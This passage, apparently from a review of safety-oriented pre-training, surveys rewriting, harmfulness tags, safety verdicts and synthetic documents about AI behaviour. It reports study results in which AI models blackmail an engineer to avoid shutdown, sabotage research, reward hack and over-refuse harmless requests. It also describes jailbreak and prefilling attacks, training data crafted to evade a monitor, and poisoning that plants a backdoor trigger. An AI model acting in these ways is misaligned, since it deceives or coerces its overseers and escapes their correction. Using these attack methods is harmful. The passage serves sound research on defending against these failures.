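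These results complicate the case for rewriting, because exposure to harmful subjects may matter about as much as explaining the harm. Maini and colleagues attribute their gain to the explanations, but Li and colleagues got a benefit from harmful text without any. In the SafeLM ablation, going from the safest documents to raw data, which adds harmful text without explaining it, lowered the ASR by 5.0 points. Replacing that text with explanations lowered it by another 5.2 points. These are differences between single models, however, and could partly be chance.

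### Missing knowledge and learned behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why deletion can work for biological weapons but fail for toxicity. Making a weapon requires precise knowledge found in a small number of documents. A model that never reads them cannot easily work out what they contain. Being toxic or agreeing to a harmful request is a tendency that requires very little information. Any model that has learned ordinary English can write an insult or begin an answer with "Sure". Deleting toxic text leaves this ability in place and removes examples that could have taught the model to recognise toxicity.

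To check this, they attacked two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers, and it was much more vulnerable to few-shot prompts, which show a model several examples of harmful requests and answers before a new request. These results support the view that filtering is a weak defence against bad behaviour. They give less support to Maini and colleagues' finding that filtering leaves a model worse off after fine-tuning, though Maini and colleagues fine-tuned on mathematics, not harmful answers.

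The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. O'Brien and colleagues used models four times larger than SafeLM and measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, while the SafeLM tests measured willingness to comply. Many harmful requests also fall between those that take almost no special knowledge, such as writing a racist joke, and those that take a lot, such as making a nerve agent. Writing a convincing fraudulent email, for example, takes some knowledge and some willingness.

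If the explanation is right, a developer should decide whether to delete or rewrite a document based on what makes it harmful. A racist pamphlet is a good candidate for rewriting, because a model can learn from it what racism looks like and why it is wrong. A laboratory procedure for making a pathogen more infectious is better deleted, because a faithful rewrite would preserve the dangerous part. A single safety score doesn't distinguish between these cases, since hate speech and instructions for serious crimes both get a 5 on Maini and colleagues' scale.

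### Rewriting during training

Rewriting whole documents has another drawback. If the model reads only the safe version, it gets no practice at responding well to harmful text, which is what a user may later give it. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, address this with a method from Meta that they call Self-Improving Pretraining. It leaves the beginning of a document unchanged and looks for a better continuation:

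1. **Split.** The method divides a training document into the text so far and the next 128 tokens. In the invented forum post, the text so far might be the complaint about the union official, and the next tokens the home address.
2. **Rewrite.** A stronger, finished model rewrites those 128 tokens if they are unsafe. The new continuation might say that publishing the address would endanger the family.
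3. **Generate.** The model in training writes one or more continuations of its own.
4. **Judge.** A finished model scores the candidates for qualities such as safety, factual accuracy or coherence.
5. **Update.** Training makes the best candidate more likely. In one version, it also makes the worst candidate less likely.

Early in training, the model's own continuations are poor, so the judge mostly picks the original or rewritten text. Later, it picks the model's continuations more often. The set of candidates varied between experiments, and some left out the rewriting.

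Tan and colleagues had to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to do the rewriting because it tended to refuse to rewrite unsafe text. For a safe passage, they gave the model a reward of 1 for copying the passage exactly and 0 for anything else. For an unsafe passage, the reward was the average of a safety score and a quality score. The trained rewriter kept about 98% of the tokens in safe passages and 63% in unsafe ones. It is therefore less likely than SafeLM's pipeline to lose harmless details. For example, a document about the Christmas holidays should stay almost unchanged.

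Tan and colleagues mostly tested the method by continuing the pre-training of a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters. When they rewarded safety and quality, the average safety score rose from 76.9 to 91.1. When they rewarded factual accuracy and quality, the factuality score rose from 42.3 to 57.6. When they rewarded quality alone, a judge preferred the new model's text to the original model's 86.3% of the time. Each run produced a separate model, and they found that training for safety did not also optimise factual accuracy, or the reverse.

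Simply training on rewritten passages raised the safety score to about 85, so rewriting helped, but having the model generate continuations and judging them helped more. In the run with the best safety score, the candidates were 16 of the model's own continuations and the original text. That run didn't use the rewriter, so its result isn't evidence for rewriting. The runs for factual accuracy and quality didn't use the rewriter either.

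In models trained from scratch, rewriting seemed to account for almost all of the safety gain. It raised the safety score from 85.2 to 96.7, and adding the judge and the model's own continuations raised it only to 97.5. But these models had little training and wrote badly. A judge preferred the standard model's text to that of the original Llama 2 model only 1.3% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the model trained on rewritten passages and 32.4% for the one trained with the full method.

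Text that makes no sense is rarely unsafe, so a model that writes incoherently can get a good safety score. The barely trained standard model scored 85.2, well above the 76.9 of the fully trained Llama 2 model. In another experiment, a model trained only on its own continuations ended up producing meaningless but safe text. The score of 96.7 therefore probably overstates how much rewriting would help a competent model.

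The factuality result has a different weakness. The same model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the continuations during training and graded most of the factuality tests, so the trained model may partly have learned to write what this judge scores highly. TruthfulQA avoids this problem because its multiple-choice questions need no judge. On the version with one correct answer per question, the score rose 5.3 points, from 22.4 to 27.7, compared with a 15-point rise in the overall average.

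## Marking unsafe passages inside the text

Developers can leave a harmful passage in the training text and mark it as harmful, instead of deleting or rewriting it. The marks apply to a sentence or short passage, unlike source or topic labels, which describe a whole document. The model still trains on the passage, which should help it recognise similar text later. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites earlier findings that models trained on less toxic text are worse at identifying toxic text. But the model may also learn to produce harmful text.

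### Good and bad sentences

Much of the later work builds on an experiment in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. An automatic classifier rated the toxicity of every sentence, and the researchers marked each one as "good" or "bad" by putting one of two new tokens in front of it. When generating text after training, they started each text with the "good" token and prevented the model from writing the "bad" one.

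For a sentence opening x, Bayes' rule gives the effect of the token:

p(x | good) = p(x) × p(good | x) / p(good)

Suppose 90% of sentences are good. An opening has a probability of 0.02 in ordinary text, but only 9% of the sentences that begin this way are good. After the "good" token, the opening's probability is 0.02 × 0.09 / 0.9 = 0.002, a tenth of what it was. The model seldom starts a bad sentence after this token, although it has still learned from the bad sentences in its training data.

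The average toxicity score of the models' output fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with the tokens. The same classifier labelled the training text and scored the output, so part of this reduction might not appear under a different classifier.

Korbak and colleagues ran similar experiments on leaks of personal information and on badly formatted Python code. Deleting the worst documents was also effective in all three cases. But for personal information and code, deletion reduced the model's general ability more than any other method they tried, judging by how far the model's predictions diverged from GPT-3's.

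They also tested adding the labels later in training. On personal information, labels throughout training gave a score of 0.0013 (lower is better), labels in only the second half gave 0.0018, and labels in only the last tenth gave 0.0023. Even a tenth of training is a larger share than post-training usually gets.

Labelling sentences worked much better than labelling whole documents. Leaving a random 1% of sentences unlabelled slightly improved general ability, probably for the same reason that a cooldown on plain text helps a model trained on text with web addresses. Both details recur in later work.

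The models remained open to attack. Another language model wrote prompts meant to elicit offensive text and improved them over ten rounds. The labelled model stayed far less toxic than the ordinary one, but its toxicity score was still rising at the end.

### Harmfulness tags and SafeBeam

Maini and colleagues marked only the unsafe text when they trained SafeLM. They inserted a special token, called a harmfulness tag, at random positions amounting to 5% of the length of each unsafe passage. The model learned to predict the tag like any other token.

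This turns the tag's probability into a measure of harm. If the tag has a 5% chance of appearing at each position in unsafe text and no chance in safe text, the best prediction is

p(tag next) = 0.05 × p(the text is unsafe)

A tag probability of 0.04 therefore means that the model considers the text 80% likely to be unsafe.

SafeBeam uses this measure while the model writes. It is a version of beam search, a method that keeps several partial answers, called beams, and extends them all in parallel. Suppose a user asks for the home address of the union official in Port Ellery, and SafeBeam is keeping two beams. "The official lives" has a probability of 0.30 so far, and "I can't share" has 0.20. One step goes as follows, with invented probabilities:

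1. **Extend.** The model adds its two likeliest next words to each beam, which gives four candidates.
2. **Look ahead.** For each candidate, it computes the probability that the next token would be the harmfulness tag.
3. **Discard.** SafeBeam drops the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. **Select.** From the rest, it keeps the two most probable candidates as the new beams.

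| Candidate | Probability of the text | Probability of the tag next | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official lives at | 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.040 | Drops it |
| The official lives in | 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.015 | Drops it |
| I can't share that | 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.002 | Keeps it |
| I can't share private | 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.001 | Keeps it |

Ordinary beam search would have kept "The official lives at" and "I can't share that" because they are the two most probable texts, and it might have printed the address a few steps later.

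SafeBeam always discards half the candidates, whatever their tag probabilities. Two survive even if all four begin a harmful answer, and if all four are harmless, it may discard the best one over a trivial difference. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* used ten beams and found that models that had seen tags from the start of training refused harmless requests slightly more often under SafeBeam, though their answers were more often helpful when they did respond. These models' internal activations also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly.

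Because tags are placed at random, a 100-token unsafe passage has only a 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6% chance of containing none, so a model that has learned the pattern well should treat a long stretch without tags as evidence that the text is safe. The model's own answers contain no tags, so its estimate of harm could fall as it writes. This may not be a problem for SafeBeam, because it only compares candidates of equal length.

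### Tags in pre-training and in fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues tested whether a developer could leave the pre-training data untagged and introduce the tags only in post-training. After benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, the model trained this way had an attack success rate (ASR) of about 30%, compared with about 8% for the model with tags in pre-training. They also compared tagging 3%, 5% and 10% of positions, and 5% gave the lowest ASR.

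The gap of 22 points probably overstates the effect of timing. The 8% model seems to have been trained with SafeLM's rewritten documents, refusal dialogues and moral lessons as well as tags, while "standard pre-training" suggests that the other model had none of these. Those three additions had already lowered the ASR to 20.0% without tags. The fall from 20.0% to the paper's headline figure of 8.4% is therefore a closer estimate of the combined effect of tags and SafeBeam. Isolating the effect of timing would require two models trained on the same documents, one with tags introduced in pre-training and the other with tags introduced only afterwards.

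SafeBeam is also optional. Anyone who downloads SafeLM can generate text without it, and the tags then have much less effect.

### A verdict after every segment

In *Beyond Safe Data*, researchers at Tsinghua University point out that a randomly placed tag may come before the harmful words it is supposed to mark. The model then gets little practice at judging what it has just read. Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, puts a judgement at regular intervals:

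1. **Split.** They divide each document into segments of whole sentences, with at most 100 words in each.
2. **Judge.** A small classifier with 0.6 billion parameters, Qwen3Guard, decides whether each segment is safe.
3. **Insert.** They write the verdict after the segment, between two markers. An unsafe verdict also names the kind of harm.
4. **Stop.** After an unsafe verdict they add the token that ends a text, so that the model learns to stop there.

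In the invented forum post about the union official, the opening complaint would get the verdict "Safe". The segment with the home address would get "Unsafe" and a category such as privacy, followed by the end-of-text token.

Post-training has to use the same format, so the researchers split the example answers in the same way and put a verdict after each segment. They also start each answer with a verdict on the user's request. The finished model therefore writes a verdict on the request, then up to 100 words of its answer, then a verdict on those words, and continues only if that verdict is safe.

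JT-Safe-V2 puts its masked risk labels before the document, so the model receives a ready-made judgement. A model trained on safety reflections has to produce the judgement itself after reading the text. This gives it practice at inferring the label, a skill that metadata conditioning tends not to train.

### The experiments with 1.7 billion parameters

The Tsinghua researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, and gave them all post-training that included refusals. Every model refused nearly all plainly harmful requests, so the useful comparisons came from two kinds of attack. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first few characters of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. In the other, a program optimises a string of text to make the model comply, and the attacker adds that string to the request.

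The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model complied with. The optimised strings were tested on two sets of requests, DirectHarm4 and AdvBench.

| Where the model saw verdicts | Prefilling | Optimised string, DirectHarm4 | Optimised string, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.24% | 21.19% | 35.70% |
| Pre-training only | 65.45% | 22.37% | 60.15% |
| Post-training only | 17.68% | 4.89% | 7.41% |
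| Both | 7.47% | 2.89% | 1.56% |

Verdicts in pre-training did not help without matching post-training, and on AdvBench a model with verdicts only in pre-training did much worse than one trained without any verdicts. Most of the protection came from verdicts in post-training, which cut compliance with prefilled requests by about 47 points. Adding verdicts to pre-training cut it by another 10 points, which more than halved the number of successful attacks. SafeLM, tested for comparison, complied with 60.91% of the prefilled requests.

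The model with verdicts in both stages also identified more of the unsafe responses (a measure called recall), at 91.22% compared with 80.35% for the model with verdicts only in post-training. Its precision, the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that were correct, was lower, at 94.89% compared with 97.75%. For every 1,000 unsafe responses in the test, the model with verdicts in both stages wrongly flagged about 49 safe ones, compared with about 18 for the other model.

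The advantage may shrink in larger models. The researchers repeated the comparison at four sizes, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Models trained with verdicts in both stages recognized harm best at every size, but those with verdicts only in post-training improved quickly with size. The researchers suggest that developers of large models could label only a later part of the pre-training text.

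Frequent verdicts worked best. In models with 360 million parameters, compliance under prefilling was 21.21% with a verdict every 100 words and 39.39% with one every 300 words. But each verdict comes after its segment, so a user could see up to 100 words of a harmful answer before the model stops, unless the developer withholds each segment until its verdict arrives.

The model with verdicts averaged 46.77 on six benchmarks of general ability, close to the standard model's 47.56. A judge rated 96.00% of its answers to harmless requests as helpful, compared with 93.67% for the standard model and 88.66% for SafeLM.

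### Does the model need to judge itself?

The trained model's recall is 91.22%. *Beyond Safe Data* reports that Qwen3Guard, the classifier that supplied the verdicts the model was trained on, correctly identified 91.3% of unsafe responses from the same benchmarks. The model therefore seems to have learned to reproduce Qwen3Guard's verdicts about as well as it could.

A developer could instead run the classifier on the model's answers. A separate classifier needs no changes to pre-training, and the developer can replace it when a better one appears. Fine-tuning the model also leaves the classifier unchanged. Neither baseline, the standard model nor SafeLM, had such a filter, so the researchers' comparison doesn't show which approach works better. Built-in verdicts avoid running a second model for every user, and they might catch harm that an outside filter misses if the model can draw on more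 than the printed text.

Labelling also takes a lot of compute compared with training a small model. Processing 100 billion tokens took about 3,200 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, apparently including short hints that a larger model wrote for one variant of the method. Training the 1.7-billion-parameter model would take only about 700 hours at the speed assumed earlier for JT-Safe. Labelling takes the same amount of compute however large the trained model is, so for a model of JT-Safe's size, it would add about a fifth to the compute needed to train on the same text.

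A longer comment may teach a model more than a verdict. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted passages of about 53 tokens in which an AI assistant reflects on the preceding text in the first person, guided by a written set of values. They added these to harmful documents and to an equal amount of harmless text. When they commented only on the harmful documents, the model resisted jailbreaks less well. This supports the Tsinghua researchers' choice to mark safe text too, which SafeLM's tags do not do. Their small-scale variants refused 13.6% to 17.2% of harmless prompts. SafeLM refused 33.2% in the same test, which casts doubt on the claim by Maini and colleagues that their method does not increase over-refusal.

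### Harmful answers from safe facts

The Tsinghua researchers also built an artificial world to test an assumption behind filtering and rewriting, that a model trained only on safe text will behave safely. MedSafetyWorld contains 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 invented outcomes, some safe and some dangerous. A drug, or a pair of drugs, leads to an outcome. Templates turn each of these links into many sentences, which can run in either direction:

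| | From drug to outcome | From outcome to drug |
|---|---|---|
| Safe outcome | "Drug A lowers blood pressure" | "Lower blood pressure can come from drug A" |
| Dangerous outcome | "Drug B causes heart failure" | "Heart failure can come from drug B" |

Only the last kind counts as harmful, because it answers someone who wants to cause heart failure. "Drug B causes heart failure" counts as safe, since a patient might need the warning.

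Even if a developer deletes every harmful sentence, the model still learns that drug B causes heart failure. It also learns from the sentences about safe outcomes how to go from an outcome back to a drug. It can then combine the two and name drug B when someone asks how to cause heart failure, although no training document gave that answer.

The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of such text, and taught them to refuse harmful questions. They then attacked each model in two ways. The prefilling attack began the model's answer with either "The" or a forged "Safe" verdict, and the researchers counted whichever worked better. The benign fine-tuning attack trained the model further on harmless questions. The table, from *Beyond Safe Data*, gives the share of harmful questions that each model answered correctly after each attack.

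| Treatment of the pre-training text | After prefilling | After benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the harmful sentences | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite them with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Delete them and add safety reflections | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Rewriting did worse than deletion, probably because a sentence that warns about a dangerous outcome can still link that outcome to the drug. This fits the view that rewriting suits hateful text better than dangerous instructions. However, the test puts SafeLM's method at a disadvantage, because its fixed template neither explains harms at length nor produces refusals.

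Verdicts in pre-training mattered more here than in the experiments on web text. A model with verdicts only in post-training answered 44.2% of harmful questions when the attacker forged a "Safe" verdict, which is worse than deletion without any verdicts. Adding verdicts to pre-training reduced this rate to 7.6%. In a harder version of the world, where drugs act through an intermediate change in the body, adding them reduced the rate from 64.2% to 16.8%.

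Stricter filtering, which deleted every sentence about a dangerous outcome in both directions, also reduced the success of both attacks almost to zero. But accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%, while the model with safety reflections scored 75.00%.

This drop looks more like a loss of particular facts than the severe loss of ability the researchers describe. The harmless questions include some about dangerous side effects, and stricter filtering had deleted the answers. If such questions make up a third of the test, as its equal groups of 500 suggest, getting all of them wrong would cut a score of 73.46% to about 49%. The model probably kept most of its ability to answer the rest. Losing every warning about side effects would be unacceptable in a medical assistant, but stricter filtering could be worthwhile for a general assistant that loses only the details of biological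 weapons.

MedSafetyWorld shows that a model can assemble a harmful answer from safe facts, but it can't show how often this happens with real text. Its harmful answers take only one simple inference from statements in the training data. Working out how to make a weapon from ordinary chemistry takes many steps, and a model may fail at any of them.

### When users control the weights

Safety reflections protect a model from fine-tuning only while its developer controls how people train and run it. The Tsinghua researchers assumed a company that keeps its weights private and lets customers fine-tune the model through an online service. The company can then mix about 30 of its own post-training examples into the customer's data. It can also start every answer with the marker that opens a verdict, which prompts the model to judge the request.

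With both precautions, the model complied with none of the harmful requests after training on GSM8K, and with 7.00% after adversarial fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. SafeLM and the standard model complied with more than 75% after the same adversarial fine-tuning, although their fine-tuning data also included a few of their own post-training examples. With SafeBeam, SafeLM still complied with more than 60%.

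Someone who downloads the weights can skip both precautions. *Beyond Safe Data* reports that without them, compliance with harmful requests rose to 20.75% after fine-tuning on GSM8K and 79.50% after adversarial fine-tuning, because the model had stopped writing the verdicts that would have interrupted its answers. The researchers tried adding a short hint to each verdict about how the text continues. With these hints, compliance under prefilling was only 0.30%, but it was still 33.50% after GSM8K training without the precautions.

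Castillo and colleagues found a similar limit when they extended good and bad labels to the 844 features of Mancelle-3B. Under one kind of adversarial prompt, steering through the separate label input kept 88% to 92% of its effect, while written instructions to two comparable models kept 19% to 26%. But when an attacker could alter the model's internal activations directly, the label input lost about as much of its effect as other steering methods.

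Marking trains a model not to use dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. Fine-tuning can undo this training and make the knowledge available again. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted fine-tuning better because they had little dangerous knowledge to recover. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights, as China Mobile did with JT-Safe-V2-35B, therefore has more reason to delete the most dangerous technical material than to mark it.

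## Adding documents about how AI systems behave

Developers can label, rewrite or tag documents they already have. They can also write new documents that the web lacks. Several laboratories have done this with documents about how AI systems behave.

A base model has only learned to continue text. When a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", the model predicts what such an assistant would do next, based on the text about AI in its training data. That text includes novels about machines that deceive their makers and research papers on how AI could go wrong. If most of it shows AI behaving badly, the model may predict bad behaviour and so produce it. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers and users don't want.

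Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report some evidence for this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario in which it could sabotage cancer research. The model behaved much better when the scenario called it Claude than when it had another name. They suggest that the model treats such a scenario as the opening of a dramatic story, and relies on what it has learned about AI characters where its safety training doesn't cover the situation.

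### The Alignment Pretraining experiment

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of the idea. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of longer and better material. They prepared the test and the added documents together:

1. **Write the questions.** Claude Opus 4.5 read articles, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety and wrote 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers an AI two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own.
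2. **Write the documents.** For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, other models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation acts well, and about as many in which it acts badly. The documents take the form of news reports, research papers, lectures, science fiction and film plots, and they explain why the AI rejected the alternative.
3. **Mix them in.** One model received the documents about good behaviour and another the documents about bad behaviour, in each case as about 1% of its training tokens.
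4. **Hold some questions back.** The researchers generated no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook.

The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same with most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
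| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, even though the filter had flagged more than 9% of the pre-training data. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model guessing between two options would pick the misaligned one about as often as the 51% observed, and a model that had learned to imitate the villains in its training text should have picked it much more often. The bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions.

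Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When told in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the ordinary model chose it 34% of the time. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. This resembles the result with 4chan posts, where a model trained on toxic text was easier to correct afterwards.

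General ability fell more than the paper's phrase "minimal safety tax" suggests. The average score over seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45%, but scores on two of them fell by 11 points. On one of these, PIQA, the model has to choose which of two methods would achieve a practical goal. Its score fell from 66% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each model was trained only once, so some of the decline could be due to chance.

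### Do the documents teach behaviour or answers?

The fall from 45% to 9% is weak evidence about behaviour in general, because the researchers wrote the documents from the test questions. For every situation in that part of the test, the training data included thousands of accounts of what a good AI did.

The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions is better evidence, because those questions had no matching documents. But the same model wrote both sets of questions, on the same kinds of risk and in the same format. A model could do well on them just by learning that the AI in such a question picks the more trustworthy-sounding option. Choosing between two written options also differs from carrying out a task. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that their models were too weak for more realistic tests.

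A replication on a stronger model supports these doubts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used a pre-trained model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good behaviour, another on as many about bad behaviour, and a third on neither. Training at this stage, between pre-training and post-training, is called midtraining. All three copies then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks, but no safety training.

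On the original questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. The two midtrained models scored about the same on five of seven tests of chat behaviour. The model trained on documents about good AI did better on a blackmail scenario, while the one trained on documents about bad AI did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model with no added documents. All three had about the same average score on tests where the model works on its own with tools, such as coding tasks that it can only pass by cheating.

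The chat results suggest that training on documents about AI alignment helps, however the AI in the story behaves. OpenAI says this may be because the documents make alignment failures more salient, so the model learns good behaviour faster in later training. If so, the documents help more by teaching the model about alignment than by giving it a character to imitate. However, the test used only one set of fictional scenarios and about 340 million tokens, and other kinds of document may do better.

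### Documents that explain a model's values

Anthropic's documents instead discuss Claude's constitution, the company's written account of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on many of these documents and on fictional stories about AIs that live up to the constitution. They then gave it a small amount of ordinary chat training and tested it in a scenario where an AI learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model resorted to blackmail in 19% of runs, down from 65%.

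Here the effect did carry over to actions, even though the stories weren't about blackmail and many described nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user. In further experiments, the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. This was an easier test than OpenAI's, because Anthropic's reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness and so pushed in the same direction as the documents.

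Anthropic has applied these methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Those models behave better, but Anthropic changed much of its other safety training at the same time, so the documents may not be the cause. Post-training data can also be very effective without such documents. Three million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct on three such scenarios from 22% to about 1%.

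Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration of what explanatory documents can add in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on identical conversations in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. The first copy had already been trained on documents that attributed these tastes to a concern for affordability, and the second on documents that attributed them to a fondness for America. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions in politics. Because the conversations were compatible with either value, the documents determined which one each copy learned.

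The researchers then used the method to reduce misconduct by AI agents. Their documents explained how an AI should think about its own replacement, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas of impermanence. Training on these documents and ordinary conversations showing good behaviour reduced Qwen2.5-32B's rate of misconduct from 68% to 5%, and Qwen3-32B's from 54% to 7%. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. With far more of these conversations, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, so part of the documents' value was in reducing the post-training data needed. The model faces the threat of replacement in the test, and replacement is also the subject of the documents, so this is a less demanding test of generalisation than the one used for Anthropic's stories.

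The evidence is mixed on whether documents should give reasons or just rules. Models that had learned only rules sometimes reinterpreted them to excuse a harmful action. Li and colleagues found that adding reasons reduced this in Qwen2.5-32B from 20% to 2%, while adding more detailed rules reduced it to 12%. But Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found little difference between rules with and without reasons. They taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a constitution through documents, conversations and reinforcement learning, then rewarded it for breaking the rules. It learned to answer harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems nearly as often as a model without the constitution. Before 92% of its harmful answers, it reasoned that its rules did not apply, in one case because a makeshift knife was "just a small weapon". This experiment may not be a fair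 test of good reasons, though, because it used odd ones that derived honesty and the avoidance of harm from America's interests.

### Knowing a value without acting on it

Training on documents seems to change what a model says about its values more easily than how it behaves. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on blog posts, emails and forum threads they wrote about a Gemini model with certain virtues. Their early models could name the virtues but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team went weeks without a positive result, and the models often lost much of their ability. Later documents improved results on most of the safety tests, but not all, and training on example conversations worked more reliably.

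In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) directly measured the gap between what models say and what they do, using models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. Documents totaling 190 million tokens described clerks who follow a charter of fair rules. The researchers then fine-tuned the largest model on 8,192 assignments in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest. In later assignments where the right crew was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

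They changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour the cheapest crew in violation of the charter, then repeated the fine-tuning. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still recited the charter and endorsed it about as much as before, so a tester who only asked about its values would have missed the change in its behaviour.

The documents were also of limited help with rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. When the fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The benefit was smaller when the documents described these two clauses without showing anyone applying them.

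In one study, adding documents made a model more misaligned. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, which means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of solving the task. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned in other ways too. They tried to break this link by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The model adopted this view and kept it when challenged. But after it learned to cheat on coding problems, it was more misaligned than a model that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. Putting the same message in the system prompt during training did prevent the misalignment.

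Jose and Stastny conclude that training on documents can create a new association but does not easily override an existing one. This fits the cheese experiment, where the model had no existing association between cream cheese and politics. The difficulty of overriding associations is a problem for the method's original purpose, which was to replace what models learn about AI from the web.

### Could the method backfire?

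A speculative forum essay, *Alignment pretraining could backfire* (2026), warns that a very capable model might recognise the added documents as fabrications because nothing else in its training text refers to them. The model could then conclude that its makers had tried to deceive it, and take on the character of a child who rebels against parents who lied.

There is no experimental evidence for this. Critics commenting on the essay replied that models already learn from many kinds of synthetic text and have no obvious reason to resent this kind. They also cited experiments by Slocum and colleagues, in which models absorbed false claims whether or not the source seemed credible. The essay's defence is that those experiments used about 20 million tokens, while *Alignment Pretraining* came with about 11 billion.

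As a remedy, both sides liked telling the model that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. A source label could easily do this. The documents would probably still work with the label, since even explicit warnings did little to keep models from absorbing plausible claims.

### Harmful effects from text that looks harmless

A developer who adds millions of machine-written documents has to check them automatically, usually by having another model screen each one for harmful content. Two studies from late 2026 show that training data can pass such a check and still do damage.

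Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, asked a Claude model to produce training data that would get past a monitor like those Anthropic uses and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded after enough tries, mostly by placing the bad behaviour inside fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately made the test one-sided, so it shows that a determined search can find such text, but not how often a model would write it by accident. Anthropic also uses fiction to teach good character, so a filter that rejected all fiction would discard the helpful stories too.

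The other study shows that the effect of a document can depend on the rest of the training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on mixtures of "poisoned" and clean examples. In one harmless version, a user called Michael asks for the name of a bird and receives a name long out of use. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B answered Michael's other questions in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. When the researchers added similar requests from other users, answered with current bird names, the rate for Michael rose to 71.9%, while the rate for other users stayed low.

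They attribute this to the contrast between the two sets of examples. In the first set, the name Michael and the subject of birds always occur together, so the data doesn't show which of them goes with the old-fashioned answers, and the model mostly links those answers to the subject. The clean examples show the subject without the old-fashioned answers, which leaves the name as the only explanation. The model then learns a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger.

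The same thing happened with misaligned behaviour. After training only on examples of reward hacking, each with a system prompt that asked for it, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt. Adding clean examples to the training data raised the rate to 15.7%, but under an ordinary assistant prompt the rate stayed near that of the untrained model. An auditor who tested only the reward hacking examples would have found them almost harmless, and the clean examples contain nothing harmful to detect.

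Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models and did not test pre-training, where most of the text is unrelated to any given set of documents. In their experiments, unrelated text weakened the effect, but the effect persisted as long as some contrasting examples remained.

### Training text written by models

These findings matter for most methods that add context, because models write much of the added text. Models wrote SafeLM's moral lessons and rewrote its web pages, and JT-Safe's training data includes invented dialogues between industry workers. The developers screened such text one document at a time, if at all.

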